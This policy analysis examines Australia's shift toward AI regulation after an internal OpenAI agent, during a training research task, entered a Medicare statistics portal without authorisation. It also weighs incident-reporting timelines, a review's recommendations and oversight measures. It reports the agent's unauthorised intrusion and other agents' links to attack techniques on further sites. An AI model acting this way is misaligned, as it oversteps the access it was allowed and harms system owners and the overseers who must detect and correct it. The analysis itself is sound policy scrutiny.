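On December 2, 2025, the government released its National AI Plan, which left out the mandatory guardrails. It replied to the Senate inquiry in April 2026, 16 months after the inquiry's final report. The reply restated the plan's position that established laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination, would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks (Australian Government, 2026).

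The government also set aside 29.8 million dollars over four years for an AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models and advise ministers. This was fairly close to what the Gradient Institute had asked for. But the new institute would not be a regulator, so it would probably depend a lot on what developers chose to share.

In a speech on July 15, 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised national AI standards, with supporting legislation in early 2027. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the speech as a shift away from the National AI Plan, which had favored voluntary guidance and targeted amendments to existing laws. Five days later, the government published a list of consumer safety priorities. One was a "digital duty of care", already promised for online services, that would make AI companies responsible for building in safety and dealing with potential harm in advance.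 In August, Parliament appointed a joint committee to examine AI and whether existing laws are adequate.

The Medicare incident, in which OpenAI's agent entered a health statistics website, can't be why Albanese gave the July speech, because the government didn't hear about the incident until September. Even so, people now tend to connect it with Australia's change of course.

The gap reviews also don't seem to be what changed ministers' minds. Baker McKenzie describes the promised standards as largely about data centers' energy and water use, artists' rights and responsible use of AI. These are reasonable subjects for legislation, but a data center that uses too much water is a different problem from an AI system that existing controls fail to contain. The government seems to have moved away from its earlier position before anyone had publicly shown the kind of safety gap it had been waiting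 for.

### Ninety-seven days

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese dated the agent's access to June 18. In Australian time, the access happened early in the morning on June 19. The agent was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and it was working on a research task about medical spending. It accessed public and non-public files on a portal with statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

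In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timeline. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. Albanese told the public on September 24, Australian time.

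| Stage | Days | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's access to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 | Better monitoring by OpenAI or the agency |
| From the record to the email | At least 29 | A duty to report |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 | An urgent channel that somebody watches |
| From the Prime Minister's office to the public | 5 | A duty to publish |

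If Australia had already required companies to report incidents within 15 days of discovery, as California does, and OpenAI discovered this one on August 12, its report would have been due on August 27, two weeks before the actual email. A 72-hour deadline would have required the report 26 days before the email. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had not yet discovered the incident. A duty to monitor agents during training might have saved more time than a duty to report, although it would also have cost more.

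The harm seems to have been small. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the files held aggregated medical statistics and that the agent had accessed no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI's review also found no evidence that the agent had reached personal records. Outsiders couldn't easily check that review because OpenAI had the agent's logs. But if the portal held only aggregated figures, they don't need the logs to conclude that the agent reached no personal records there.

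OpenAI apologized on September 28. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites during internal training and evaluation "in ways they were not authorised to", and that the company should have handled its response better. It calls the episode a new kind of cyber incident. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI also promised an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks.

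### Doubts about the break-in

Some security researchers doubted that the agent had needed to break in. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived versions of the website had directed visitors to data that anyone could open without a password. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was unclear whether the episode was a hack in the normal sense. If these doubts were right, AI added almost no risk in this case, and the government mainly needed to fix its website.

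Later evidence makes the innocent explanation less likely. Three days after Martin's article, OpenAI accepted that the access was unauthorized. The company's email to Services Australia had described a security vulnerability, and the documents tabled in November show that the agency's staff had confirmed one by September 15. Martin also reported that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had used public records to link the same group of agents to attack techniques on other websites in May and June. The portal may have been badly set up, and the agent may also have gone further than an ordinary visitor would.

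Either way, OpenAI knew for at least four weeks that its agent had reached files it shouldn't have, and the agency didn't. Australia's existing duties to report cyberattacks and data breaches generally fall on the organization that suffers them, which can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. The company whose agent did it may have no duty to disclose it. This safety gap is fairly specific, and the harm is easy to describe. A criminal could have exploited the same weakness during the twelve weeks before anyone warned the agency.

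### The review and the November plan

On the day the public learned of the incident, the government started a rapid review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* asked whether existing laws, governance and information-sharing were fit for purpose, and whether current offences and penalties were enough to deter such incidents. This was in effect a gap analysis, and it took less than seven weeks. The government could evidently do such reviews quickly when it wanted to, though this one had an actual incident to work from.

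On November 10 Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several.

- The government should consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behavior (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions) and cyber incidents caused by agents.
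- It should explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protections for developers who come forward.
- It should consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" harm, for a company whose model does something harmful after the company failed to take reasonable steps to stop it.

Accepting these recommendations created no duties. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that they set no reporting rule or start date.

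The proposed offence does not settle who bears the burden of proof. As worded, the failure to take reasonable steps is part of the offence, so prosecutors might have to prove it, mostly from the company's own records. Australia put the burden on companies in foreign bribery cases in 2024. A company whose employee pays a bribe abroad can now be guilty of failing to prevent it unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures. If Parliament copied that model, an AI developer would have to show after an incident that its controls had been good enough. This burden would be milder than having to show it before release, because most developers would never face a trial, but the prospect of a trial would give them a reason to keep evidence.

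The government went further than the recommendations. It plans to introduce safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia and to establish a regulator that could impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls during development and deployment, and notify the government rapidly of incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. These are mainly process rules, and nothing in the announced plan would require a regulator's approval before a model is released.

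Covering development matters because the agent that entered the portal was never on sale, so a law limited to products on the Australian market would not have applied to it. Albanese didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether the incident would have broken the proposed laws. Enforcement could be difficult, since the training presumably took place abroad. The government would have more influence over a company that wanted to keep selling in Australia than over one with no customers there.

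The government hasn't published the review's findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Secrecy may be justified, because a detailed report could help attackers. But although the public can read the recommendations, it can't see how the review reached its conclusion that existing law fell short. That leaves little to examine for people who doubt that Australia needs a new regulator, such as those who think better enforcement of existing law might be enough.

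Parliament's joint committee reached similar conclusions in public. In October it asked the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. He also said OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it isn't supposed to.

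The committee's final report was due on November 30 but came out early. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that it makes more than 40 recommendations, including an AI safety regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. None of them is law yet.

### Did the pause work?

Supporters of the pause can call this a success. The government waited until a specific gap appeared, the harm was minor, and ministers are now writing rules aimed at the companies that caused the problem. The 2024 guardrails would have affected a much wider range of businesses and might well not have covered the incident, because they mainly concerned systems that companies sell or use, and this was an unreleased model in training. They also might not have been in force by June 2026. So the pause probably did little to cause or prolong the incident.

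The order of events doesn't fit this account well, though. Albanese promised national standards before the government knew about the gap. The government learned of it because OpenAI reviewed its records after the attack on Hugging Face and told Australia what it had found. None of this was part of the commission's plan. If OpenAI had searched less thoroughly or not reported its findings, Australian officials might still have had no incident to cite.

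The harm was also small partly because of luck. Albanese said the direct implications were minor but that an incident elsewhere might be more serious. This argument is fair within limits. An agent that gets into a statistics portal has shown that it will enter a system without permission, but not that it could get into a hospital's drug orders, which should have much stronger protection.

Critics of the pause say the earlier lack of reported incidents meant very little because nobody was in a position to hear about them. They are clearly right about mid-2026. From June 19 to September 10, an Australian minister could have honestly said there was no evidence of an AI agent entering a government system. Australia did badly on the monitoring questions. The agency responsible seems to have learned of the access only from OpenAI's email, and OpenAI held the most useful records but apparently had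 no clear duty to share them. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that the agent had also accessed three other systems that June.

But this doesn't show that officials were missing incidents when the commission gave its advice in 2025. Agents were much less capable then, so there may have been few break-ins to miss. The commission also never claimed that a clean record proved AI safe. It asked for reviews of the law, and a good review could have found the missing reporting duty by checking who had to report what, even if no incident had occurred.

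The stronger criticism is that the pause treated cheap and expensive rules too much alike. By making any AI-specific law a last resort, the commission discouraged a reporting duty as well as the full set of guardrails, although reports would have helped the government decide whether it needed the guardrails. A reporting duty could even have met the commission's preference for technology-neutral law. Parliament could have required any company that discovers its software has entered someone else's system without permission to tell the owner within a few days, whether or not the software uses AI. This would have cost most companies nothing in most years. In the Medicare case, it could have eliminated most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email.

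In September, OpenAI said its wider review of what its agents had done would take months. If the review finds that agents were already entering Australian systems in 2025, the lack of known incidents during the commission's inquiry was partly a failure of detection. If it finds no such intrusions before May 2026, it is more likely that there were none to detect, and delaying the guardrails probably did Australia little harm. OpenAI is conducting the review itself, so the credibility of a finding of no intrusions depends on whether anyone outside the company can check the logs.
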